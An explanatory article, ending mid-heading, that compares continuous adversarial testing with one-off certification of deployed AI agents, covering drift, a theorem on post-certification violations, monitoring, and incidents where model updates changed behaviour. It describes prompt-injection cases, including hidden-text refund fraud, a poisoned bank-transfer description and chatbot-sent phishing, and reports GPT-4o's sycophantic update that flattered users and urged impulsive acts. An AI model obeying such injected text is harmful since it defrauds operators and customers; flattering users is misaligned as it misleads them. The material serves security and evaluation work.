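# Continuous adversarial testing and point-in-time certification of deployed AI agents

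## What is certified, what is tested and what changes after release

Continuous adversarial testing and point-in-time certification are two ways of checking whether an AI agent is safe enough to use. In point-in-time certification, an examiner checks the agent against stated requirements, usually before release, and customers or regulators then rely on that judgement. In continuous adversarial testing, people or programs repeatedly attack the agent while it is in use, or an exact copy of it, and update their attacks over time. The choice matters because an agent rarely stays the same after the examination. Its supplier updates its software, and the company that runs it adds features. People who want to abuse it also find new ways to do so.

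### An agent and its configuration

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT) joined to instructions, tools, data and permissions so that it can take actions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the national standards institute NIST, uses a similar definition. Its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The request covers only agents whose actions leave persistent changes in the world outside them, which includes an agent that can move money but not a chatbot that only answers questions from a help page.

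Suppose an online shop uses a customer service agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to €100 without human approval. The shop is the operator, and it rents the model from a provider, a large AI company. The shop has written a page of instructions (refund within 30 days of purchase, pass anything legal to a person), connected the order database and the payment system, and added a filter that scans email for suspicious text before the agent reads it. The configuration is the exact set of model version, instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and safeguards in use at one time. If the shop raises the refund limit to €500, it has a different configuration, although customers still write to the same address and the replies look the same.

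### What a certificate covers

The language of certification developed around manufactured goods. Its current terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which first distinguishes assessments by who performs them. If the shop tests its own agent, or hires a consultant who works under its control, that is a first-party assessment. A second party has a user's interest in the agent, such as a retail chain that is thinking of buying it or a consumer group. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. Only a third party's statement counts as certification; the shop's own statement is a declaration. An accreditation body may vouch for the certifier's competence and impartiality.

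A certifier states only that someone has demonstrated that the product fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. ISO/IEC add that this assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee. Every certificate also has a scope. A certificate for the refund agent might cover the protection of customers' addresses but not wrongful refunds, and a customer who sees only a seal on the website cannot tell what the certificate covers.

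A certificate can expire at the end of its term. Before then, the issuer can suspend it, which means temporarily restricting it for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it, either because the product no longer meets the requirements or because the holder asks. The issuer needs up-to-date information in either case. The standard calls gathering this information surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep the statement valid. Certification can therefore involve repeated assessment. It becomes point-in-time when nobody reassesses the product before the certificate expires, or when the reassessment covers only the paperwork.

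### Prompt injection and how to count it

Much of the testing of agents concerns prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, traces it to an old problem in computer security, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one input. A fraudster can write an ordinary complaint about a kettle and add, in white letters on a white background, a note "from the payments team" that approves twenty refunds to a new card. The attack succeeds if the agent pays out. Researchers call the injection direct when the attacker addresses the agent and indirect when the text reaches it through a third source. The two are hard to distinguish when an agent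 takes its orders by email.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of a similar attack on the bank's assistant. Their security firm, Blue41, sent a transfer of €0.02 with hostile text in the description field. The next time the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it would read that text and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the banking app. The attacker needed no access to the victim's device.

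The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The result depends heavily on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. After duplicates were removed, there were 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. But participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict, and they did so only 67,634 times. As a share of those submissions, the success rate is 12.8%.

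An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, a fraudster who sends a hundred emails would get through with a probability of 63%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works. Success@N has to be measured rather than calculated from the formula, because real attempts are not independent. When CAISI staff repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, where the formula would predict practically 100%. Some attacks succeed almost every time, while others keep failing. They also differ in the harm they would do. One of the five aimed to send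 a harmless email and another to steal files and demand a ransom for them, so the average over all five is a poor guide to either.

An attack success rate depends on the model's configuration and the number of attempts, and a rate reported without both means little. VentureBeat summarised the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

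### Three kinds of evidence

Tests before release are the most familiar kind. Anthropic's release documents of June 2026 list attacks by outside specialists, a live bug bounty (a reward for anyone who reports a weakness) and tests with adaptive attackers, people or automated systems that change their attacks in response to the defences. For its model Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Such tests have the great advantage of coming before any customer can lose money. But the provider ran them on its own model in its own set-ups, without the shop's refund tool or mail filter. The result can give the shop a reason to choose that model, but it is little evidence about the shop's own agent.

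Continuous adversarial testing repeatedly tests an agent against new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues planned their competition as a recurring event because fixed collections of attacks go stale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, lists rounds so far in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. It also mentions a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies actually run them, which is closer to the refund agent than a test of a bare model. These tests share the limits of any staged attack. Participants in the original competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single-step attack can do. The rates do not measure how often such attacks occur in the world.

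Monitoring means observing real use, without attacking the system, to find failures and changes. The shop would watch the daily total of refunds, the share that staff later reverse, and complaints. It would also keep incident reports, which are written accounts of what went wrong and for whom. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly to include any measurement after release, which it divides into six categories, one of them security. The narrower sense is more useful here because watching and attacking fail in different ways. Monitoring can catch only what has happened and left a trace. In one competition scenario, a hijacked email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal summary and has nothing to report. Participants in NIST's workshops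 also complained that companies have little incentive to file incident reports and that much depends on what reaches the news.

The frequency of "continuous" testing varies in practice, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes checks that run on a schedule and after every relevant change, such as a model update or a new permission. These checks test whether the agent still works, but the same timetable would suit attacks. AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for agents, sets a quarterly interval for attacks. If the shop tests quarterly and introduces a flaw the day after a test, the flaw can stay open for about three months. Testing at every change would catch it, but would miss a new attack technique that appears while nothing in the shop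 changes. Levy and Berger point out that frequent checks bring expense and false alarms, and they would reserve the strict regime for agents that do important work. Under any regime, someone has to decide the retest triggers, the events that require testing to be repeated.

### Four sources of drift

Drift is any change in the agent, its surroundings or its attackers after approval that makes earlier test results less representative. Few studies address it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems and assigned only 14 to the question of whether results stay valid over time.

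**The provider changes the model.** The shop's provider retires the old version, and the new one interprets "within 30 days" more generously, even though the shop has changed nothing. A newer model can also be more vulnerable to some attacks. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web-browsing agents against an adaptive attacker, includes two generations of one product line. Attacks hidden in the web environment succeeded between 8.3% and 24.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on their type, but no type exceeded 2.3% against Sonnet 5.5. Direct prompt injection succeeded more often against the newer model, rising from 22.5% to 39.8%. An operator who had tested only one of these routes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

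**The operator changes instructions, tools or permissions.** Before Christmas the shop raises the refund limit and lets the agent email customers a transcript of their conversation. Attackers can exploit the transcript feature, though it looks less risky than the higher refund limit. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bug bounties from customer service chatbots. One of his techniques used this feature. He forged a sender address to pose as a genuine customer, then typed an instruction that made the chatbot send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's trusted address.

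**Users and data change.** The shop starts selling abroad, customers write in languages that no tester tried, and the returns policy in the agent's database is last year's. The agent still answers fluently. Levy and Berger call this silent degradation. They encountered the problem in the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff had built an agent for sensitive work. When asked, nobody there could say how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert.

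**Attackers can learn new methods after release.** The refund agent and its customers may stay the same while a post on a criminals' forum explains which wording gets past the agent. On an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks for that model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast on GPT-5.2, where familiar injected instructions worked 0.2% of the time and a new type of attack worked 49.1% of the time. Learning adds less when the first attacker is already good. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) tested an unchanged web agent against three successive versions of an automated attacker in a simulated web. Under attack, the agent failed 39.8%, then 42.4%, then 46.0% of the tasks it had completed when left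 alone. Outside the laboratory, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

These changes are detected in different ways. Someone logs a new model version or a new tool, so it can trigger a retest if the provider tells the operator and the operator tells the certifier. Stale data and unfamiliar customers are more likely to show up in monitoring. A new attack changes nothing that the shop records, so unless it causes a loss or someone outside gives a warning, only new adversarial tests will reveal it.

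Certificates, attack campaigns and the rules for cars, banks and medical devices differ too much to compare with a single score. But we can compare what the examiners detected, what they missed, who found what they missed, what triggered a retest (a date, a change or an accident), and who saw the results. For example, a shop may know that one email in a hundred can trick its agent, while its customers know only that the agent has a certificate.

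## A mathematical result: what a passed test says about later behaviour

Suppose an examiner sends the refund agent 300 test emails and the agent handles every one correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails rarely will often pass 300 tests in a row. If it fails with probability *p* on each email, independently of the others, it passes all 300 with probability (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% at *p* = 1%. An agent with a failure rate above 1% would therefore pass all 300 less than one time in twenty, so statisticians put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. For *n* tests passed without a failure, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

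A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit is also higher for any subgroup. If only 30 of the test emails were in German, the failure rate on German mail could still be nearly 10% despite the clean result.

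Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule may overstate how common such a side effect is. The 1% is likewise a ceiling, and the agent's true failure rate may be much lower.

Even when a published test records no successes, this limit can be well above zero. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against its model Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, the limit would be 2.3%. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, searched the safety documents of eight AI developers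 for claims of zero or near-zero results in tests where success would indicate a risk. OpenAI had seen no successes in 10 runs of one task, and Google DeepMind's model had solved none of 13 hacking challenges. Treated as independent trials, these results give limits of 26% and 21%. Four other developers gave no denominator in the claims that Singh selected, so readers can't calculate a limit for them.

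The 3/*n* limit also depends on future tasks resembling the test tasks. If the examiner picks 300 emails at random from last month's mail, a clean result is good evidence about ordinary mistakes. But a fraudster searches for an email that will fool the agent, and a clean result on 300 ordinary complaints about kettles gives the shop very little evidence about whether such an email exists.

### When repeated attempts are not independent

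The fraudster's 63% chance of getting through with a hundred emails assumed that the attempts were independent. Measured results can fall well short of such predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one model, against which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

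A mixture of strong and weak targets would explain the gap. Suppose that half of the things an attacker might want from an agent are impossible to get, and that attempts at the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on each target reach only 43% of the targets instead of 63%, because half of the attempts have no chance of success. Whenever targets differ like this, the formula overstates the average chance of success. It can also understate it, because an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the first attempt suggests.

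A tester also learns more per attempt by varying an attack than by repeating it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested injected instructions on models with downloadable weights and counted a success whenever the model issued the tool call that the attacker wanted. When the wording varied, attempts were close to independent, and the estimated chance of at least one success was 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. When the same prompt was sent ten times, the estimate was 93.6%.

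Failures can also be linked across companies. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several tasks and several model families. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on other models in 44% to 81% of cases, while attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If a thousand shops rent the same model and each sends it the same 300 test emails, they have in effect run 300 tests, not 300,000. Their losses may also come in the same week, when an attack email that works starts to circulate.

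### Singh's theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent behaves in use as it did in the examination. Singh's theorem drops that assumption and concerns how many additional violations an attacker can cause after the agent is certified. A violation is any outcome that the rules forbid, such as a payment to the wrong account. The examiner watches the agent perform a series of tasks and issues a certificate when the evidence is strong enough. The theorem covers examiners who adapt their tests to earlier results and keep some of their choices secret.

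The result depends on five conditions. The certificate cannot be revoked. The attacker can see that the examiner has issued it. Afterwards, nobody inspects the agent, or nobody acts on what they see. The attacker is an outsider who can still interfere, for instance by sending emails that the agent reads. Finally, everything the examiner observes is the same as it would be without an attacker.

The result uses four quantities:

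- *H* is the number of tasks that the agent performs after certification without inspection.
- *p* is the probability of a violation in each task when nobody attacks.
- *v* is the higher probability of a violation when the attacker interferes.
- *γ* is the largest acceptable probability that the examiner refuses a certificate to an unattacked agent. Such an agent therefore passes with probability at least 1 − *γ*.

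An attacker can then cause, on average, at least *H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*) more violations than would have occurred if the certified agent had been left alone.

An examiner who sees the same evidence reaches the same decision with the same probability, so the agent gets its certificate with probability at least 1 − *γ*. In each of the *H* tasks that follow, the probability of a violation is *v* instead of *p*. Multiplying 1 − *γ*, *H* and the difference *v* − *p* gives the bound.

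For example, suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 emails after certification. It makes a forbidden payment 2% of the time without an attack and 20% of the time under attack, and the examiner passes 95% of unattacked agents. The bound is 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.02) × 0.95 = 171 extra violations, in addition to the about 20 that a certified agent would commit without an attack. With 10,000 emails, the bound is 1,710. The formula does not include the number of tests in the examination.

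Singh also measured the effect on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The agent earned its certificate in all 48 examinations. After each one, Singh gave it four further tasks, once with an attacker and once without, and nobody intervened. Under attack, 96 of 192 tasks ended in a violation. Without an attacker, none of 191 did, and one more timed out. The agent completed 67% of its users' tasks under attack and 69% without, so a bank that tracked only task completion would have seen little sign of the violations.

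### Why a stricter examination does not help

Making the examination harder, with more tests or a higher threshold, does not lower the bound if good agents still pass 95% of the time, because 1 − *γ* is still 0.95 and the bound is still 171. Issuing the certificate later makes no difference either if the same number of uninspected tasks follows. The examiner can lower the bound by failing more good agents. If only half of them pass, it falls to 90, and if none pass it falls to zero, but then there is no certificate to rely on.

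A stricter test also needs more trials. In one of Singh's settings, simulated robots plan a shared job with the help of language models, and a violation is a command that brings them too close together. The examination's reference rate for such commands is 45%, even without an attack. Suppose an examiner wants to tell a rate of 45% from one of 46%, passing 95% of systems at the lower rate and at most 0.625% at the higher. Any procedure that achieves this needs at least 22,942 trials on average, but the examination allowed 40. The examiner would need 56 trials even to tell 45% from 65%.

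The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference that the examiner wants to detect, so halving the difference quadruples the number. Detecting a two-point difference takes 5,747 trials, about a quarter of the 22,942 needed for one point. Both numbers are much larger than the 300 clean tests needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, because chance variation is largest when violations happen about half the time. Even 22,942 trials would only give the examiner a more precise estimate of how the robots behave when nobody attacks them.

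An examination can help reduce *v*, however. If the examiner attacks the refund agent and the shop repairs the weaknesses found, the violation rate under attack might fall from 20% to 5%, which would lower the bound from 171 to 28.5.

But the *v* in the formula applies to later attackers, who may have methods the examiner lacked, like the new attacks CAISI developed.

### A certificate that someone can revoke

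Inspecting the agent after certification removes one of the theorem's conditions. Unannounced spot checks are the simplest way to do this, but a few checks will probably miss a short attack. If an attack lasts *a* within a period *T*, *K* checks at independent random moments all miss it with probability (1 − *a*/*T*)^*K*. Four random checks a year miss a week-long attack 93% of the time, and 52 checks still miss it 36% of the time.

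Singh's remedy is to monitor every task and revoke the agent's certificate if its record becomes too bad, which permanently stops the agent from working. The examiner first registers a reference rate *p*₀, the highest violation rate that counts as normal. A monitor then keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the record so far would be at some higher violation rate than at *p*₀.

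Suppose the reference rate is 5% and the suspected rate is 50%. The ratio starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 10 (0.50/0.05), and each clean task multiplies it by about 0.53 (0.50/0.95). The monitor raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, so two violations at the start are enough. For an unattacked agent whose violation rate never exceeds 5%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with €1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching €20, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, even though the monitor checks after every task.

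A monitor that compares the record with only one suspected rate can miss violations that occur at a different rate. If the agent commits one violation in every five tasks, four times the reference rate, each group of five multiplies the ratio by 10 × 0.53^4, or about 0.77, so the evidence shrinks while the violations continue. Singh therefore averages the ratios for many suspected rates between *p*₀ and 100%. The ratio for a rate of 20% doubles with every five such tasks, and over a long run it raises the average above the threshold.

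With this mixture monitor, the number of violations above the reference rate can never exceed

√(½*H*(ln(*H*/*α*) + *ε*)) + 1,

where *α* is the permitted probability of a false alarm and *ε* = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀). The bound applies when *H* is at least 8, and it holds even if the attacker knows the monitor's rule and can read its current value. It grows roughly with the square root of *H*, while the damage without a monitor grows in proportion to *H*. With a reference rate of 2% and *α* = 5%, the excess over 1,000 tasks is at most 106, compared with 171 in the earlier example. Over 100,000 tasks it is at most about 1,160, compared with 17,100.

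This advantage depends on an accurate reference rate. If the shop registers 5% when its agent's normal rate is 2%, the monitor treats a rise from 2% to 5% as normal, which adds 3,000 violations over 100,000 tasks. The bound is also useless for very short runs, where it exceeds the number of tasks. When Singh applied the monitor to the recorded four-task runs under attack, violations fell only from 2.00 to 1.56 per run.

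A live experiment on the banking benchmark used longer runs. Singh compared 48 matched runs of up to 24 tasks, all under attack, with and without monitoring:

| | No monitor | Monitor with one suspected rate | Mixture monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |
| Tasks performed per run | 24.00 | 16.69 | 12.21 |
| Runs stopped by an alarm | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 45 of 48 |

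The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent performed almost in half. Without a monitor, half of all tasks ended in a violation. At that rate, the 12.21 tasks performed with the monitor would have produced about 6.1 violations, so roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 avoided violations were due to the agent performing fewer tasks. The other 2.3 were due to the violation rate falling from 50% to 31% in the tasks it did perform. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 further runs without an attack, but this was an easy test because the agent committed no violations in those runs.

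### Which conditions hold for ordinary products

Two of the theorem's conditions are common. Companies display their certificates publicly, so attackers can see them. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, so outsiders keep access to it for as long as the service runs. An internal agent that reads only documents written by the company's own staff is less exposed, and this restriction can mean that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

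Issuers can formally revoke most certificates, but if nobody collects evidence about the agent's behaviour, that power has no effect until a customer complains or a journalist asks questions. Until then, the certificate is irrevocable for the purposes of the theorem.

Practice varies more on whether anyone inspects an agent's later operation. Singh notes that the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they enter the market, and that NIST's risk management framework also calls for monitoring. But the mathematical guarantee requires a trustworthy verdict on every task before the next one begins, and a monitoring plan alone doesn't ensure that. In the benchmark, a program could check at once whether money had gone to the attacker's account or a password had changed. The refund shop may not learn that a refund was wrongful until its accountant reviews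 the month's payments. If verdicts arrive two weeks late and the agent handles 100 emails a day, it will handle another 1,400 before the alarm can sound.

The bound depends on how many hostile emails the agent receives and how often attacks succeed. Most of the shop's mail comes from genuine customers. If an attacker sends only 50 of the 1,000 emails, *H* is effectively 50 and the bound falls from 171 to about 9. Singh's banking agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, and attacks on it succeeded about half the time. Newer models resist attacks much better. If each of 1,000 tasks were a 15-attempt campaign with the 2.0% success rate that The Decoder gives for Opus 5, and the agent never failed otherwise, the bound would be 19. An operator with a resistant model and few hostile messages may reasonably decide that the risk is tolerable for small refunds.

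It would be harder to accept for large payments, because the theorem concerns the number of violations, not their cost. A monitor reacts after a violation, so it cannot undo a single transfer that empties an account. Singh concludes that where the first violation is irreversible, the action itself needs a trusted constraint. For the shop, this could be the €100 limit on refunds without human approval. Permanent revocation also makes sabotage possible, since a competitor who found one working attack could use it twice to shut the agent down. A real operator would therefore probably want a human review and a way to restart.

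The experiments do not show how often attackers exploit certified products. They were simulations, with no customers or physical robots, and Singh has not released the code or the individual records. The theorem does not depend on the experiments, and anyone can check its proof. It concerns an outside attacker; a model that recognises tests is a separate problem. The arithmetic, however, also applies without an attacker. If a provider's update raises the refund agent's violation rate from 2% to 20%, the next 1,000 emails will lead to about 180 extra violations, and the shop first has to notice that the new version differs from the old one.

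## Model updates that changed behaviour after release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described changes that made their own products worse and that their internal tests failed to catch. In each case, the problem became clear only once people were using the product.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes that drew wide attention, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling primes from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

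*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argued that the results showed a change in the model's behaviour but not a loss of ability. The automatic judge rejected the June version's code because it had formatting marks around it. The questions about prime numbers were also flawed, because every number in the original test was prime. In most cases neither version really checked for divisors. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version "not prime".

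The critics were right about the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The drop in accuracy on prime-number questions remained when they added 500 non-primes, perhaps because these included even numbers and other easy cases that the critics had left out of their own test.

A change of format can still break an agent, because the software around the model requires answers in a fixed form. Chen and colleagues also tested a ready-made agent that looked up answers in Wikipedia. With GPT-4, it matched the correct answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. This was partly because the March version often didn't follow the required format, so the software returned an error even when the model had found the answer.

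### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained how the update had passed review.

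Automated tests had measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. OpenAI's own experts had spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns.

The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update.

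The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often like flattery. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that learned to get good ratings by flattering people would therefore look better in the test. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

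OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its approval process. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even small updates together with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a company that retests only when its provider announces a change would have had no reason to retest.

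### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces complaints about Claude in August and early September to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. OpenAI, by contrast, had changed its model on purpose.

**Requests went to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 reached servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. After one message was misrouted, later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected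 the routing on 4 September.

A configuration error on 25 August caused some servers to sometimes give a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

**A software flaw sometimes removed the most probable next word from Claude's options.** Claude writes by repeatedly choosing among the most probable next words. The flaw was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. Anthropic unknowingly hid the flaw with a workaround in December 2024, then exposed it in August 2025 by removing the workaround. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the flaw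 affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic thanked users in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

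Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it now runs continuously on the production systems that serve customers. Testing there could catch a routing error that never occurs in a test environment. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. A unit test would find a missing word more directly than monitoring for a drop in answer quality. But it could also have missed the compiler flaw, which came and went depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

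### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three changes to the software around the model affected Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits. Internal tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly weaker results but much faster answers. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

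On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

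On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that some complained Anthropic had made them doubt their own experience. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, test every change to its system prompt on each model, and release riskier changes gradually.

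### How many tests it takes to notice a change

Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes on 2% of emails and a new model version raises this to 5%. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise (statisticians call this 80% power). It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the usual significance level. The standard formula for the number of tests of each version is

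*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average. With rates of 2% and 5%, *n* is about 590. The shop would expect about 12 failures from the old version and 30 from the new one. With only 100 tests of each, it would expect two and five, a difference that chance often produces.

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 20% takes about 50 tests of each version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. Rare faults are even harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the shop's failure rate would rise from 2% to about 2.8%. Detecting that rise would take about 5,700 tests of each version, and more if some misrouted requests still produced good answers.

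The delay depends on how often the shop runs these tests. If a change happens at a random moment, the next round is on average half an interval away. Each round has an 80% chance of detecting the change, so misses add another quarter of an interval on average. The table assumes 590 tests per round, a baseline already measured on the old version, and 100 real emails a day, with three more going wrong each day than before the change.

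| Interval between rounds | Tests per year | Average delay | Extra mistakes before detection | False alarms per year if nothing changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three months | 2,360 | 68 days | 205 | 0.2 |
| One month | 7,080 | 23 days | 68 | 0.6 |
| One week | 30,680 | 5 days | 16 | 2.6 |
| One day | 215,350 | 18 hours | 2 | 18 |

Spreading the tests out doesn't remove the delay. At 20 tests a day, the shop needs about 30 days to collect 590 results from the new version. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the shop would then need more tests or would miss more real changes. There is no agreed way to choose the threshold. In NIST's workshops, Rao and colleagues found that how to set baselines and which deviations should trigger a review were still open problems. They also heard that testers often lack correct answers to compare results against.

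### Cheaper signs that something has changed

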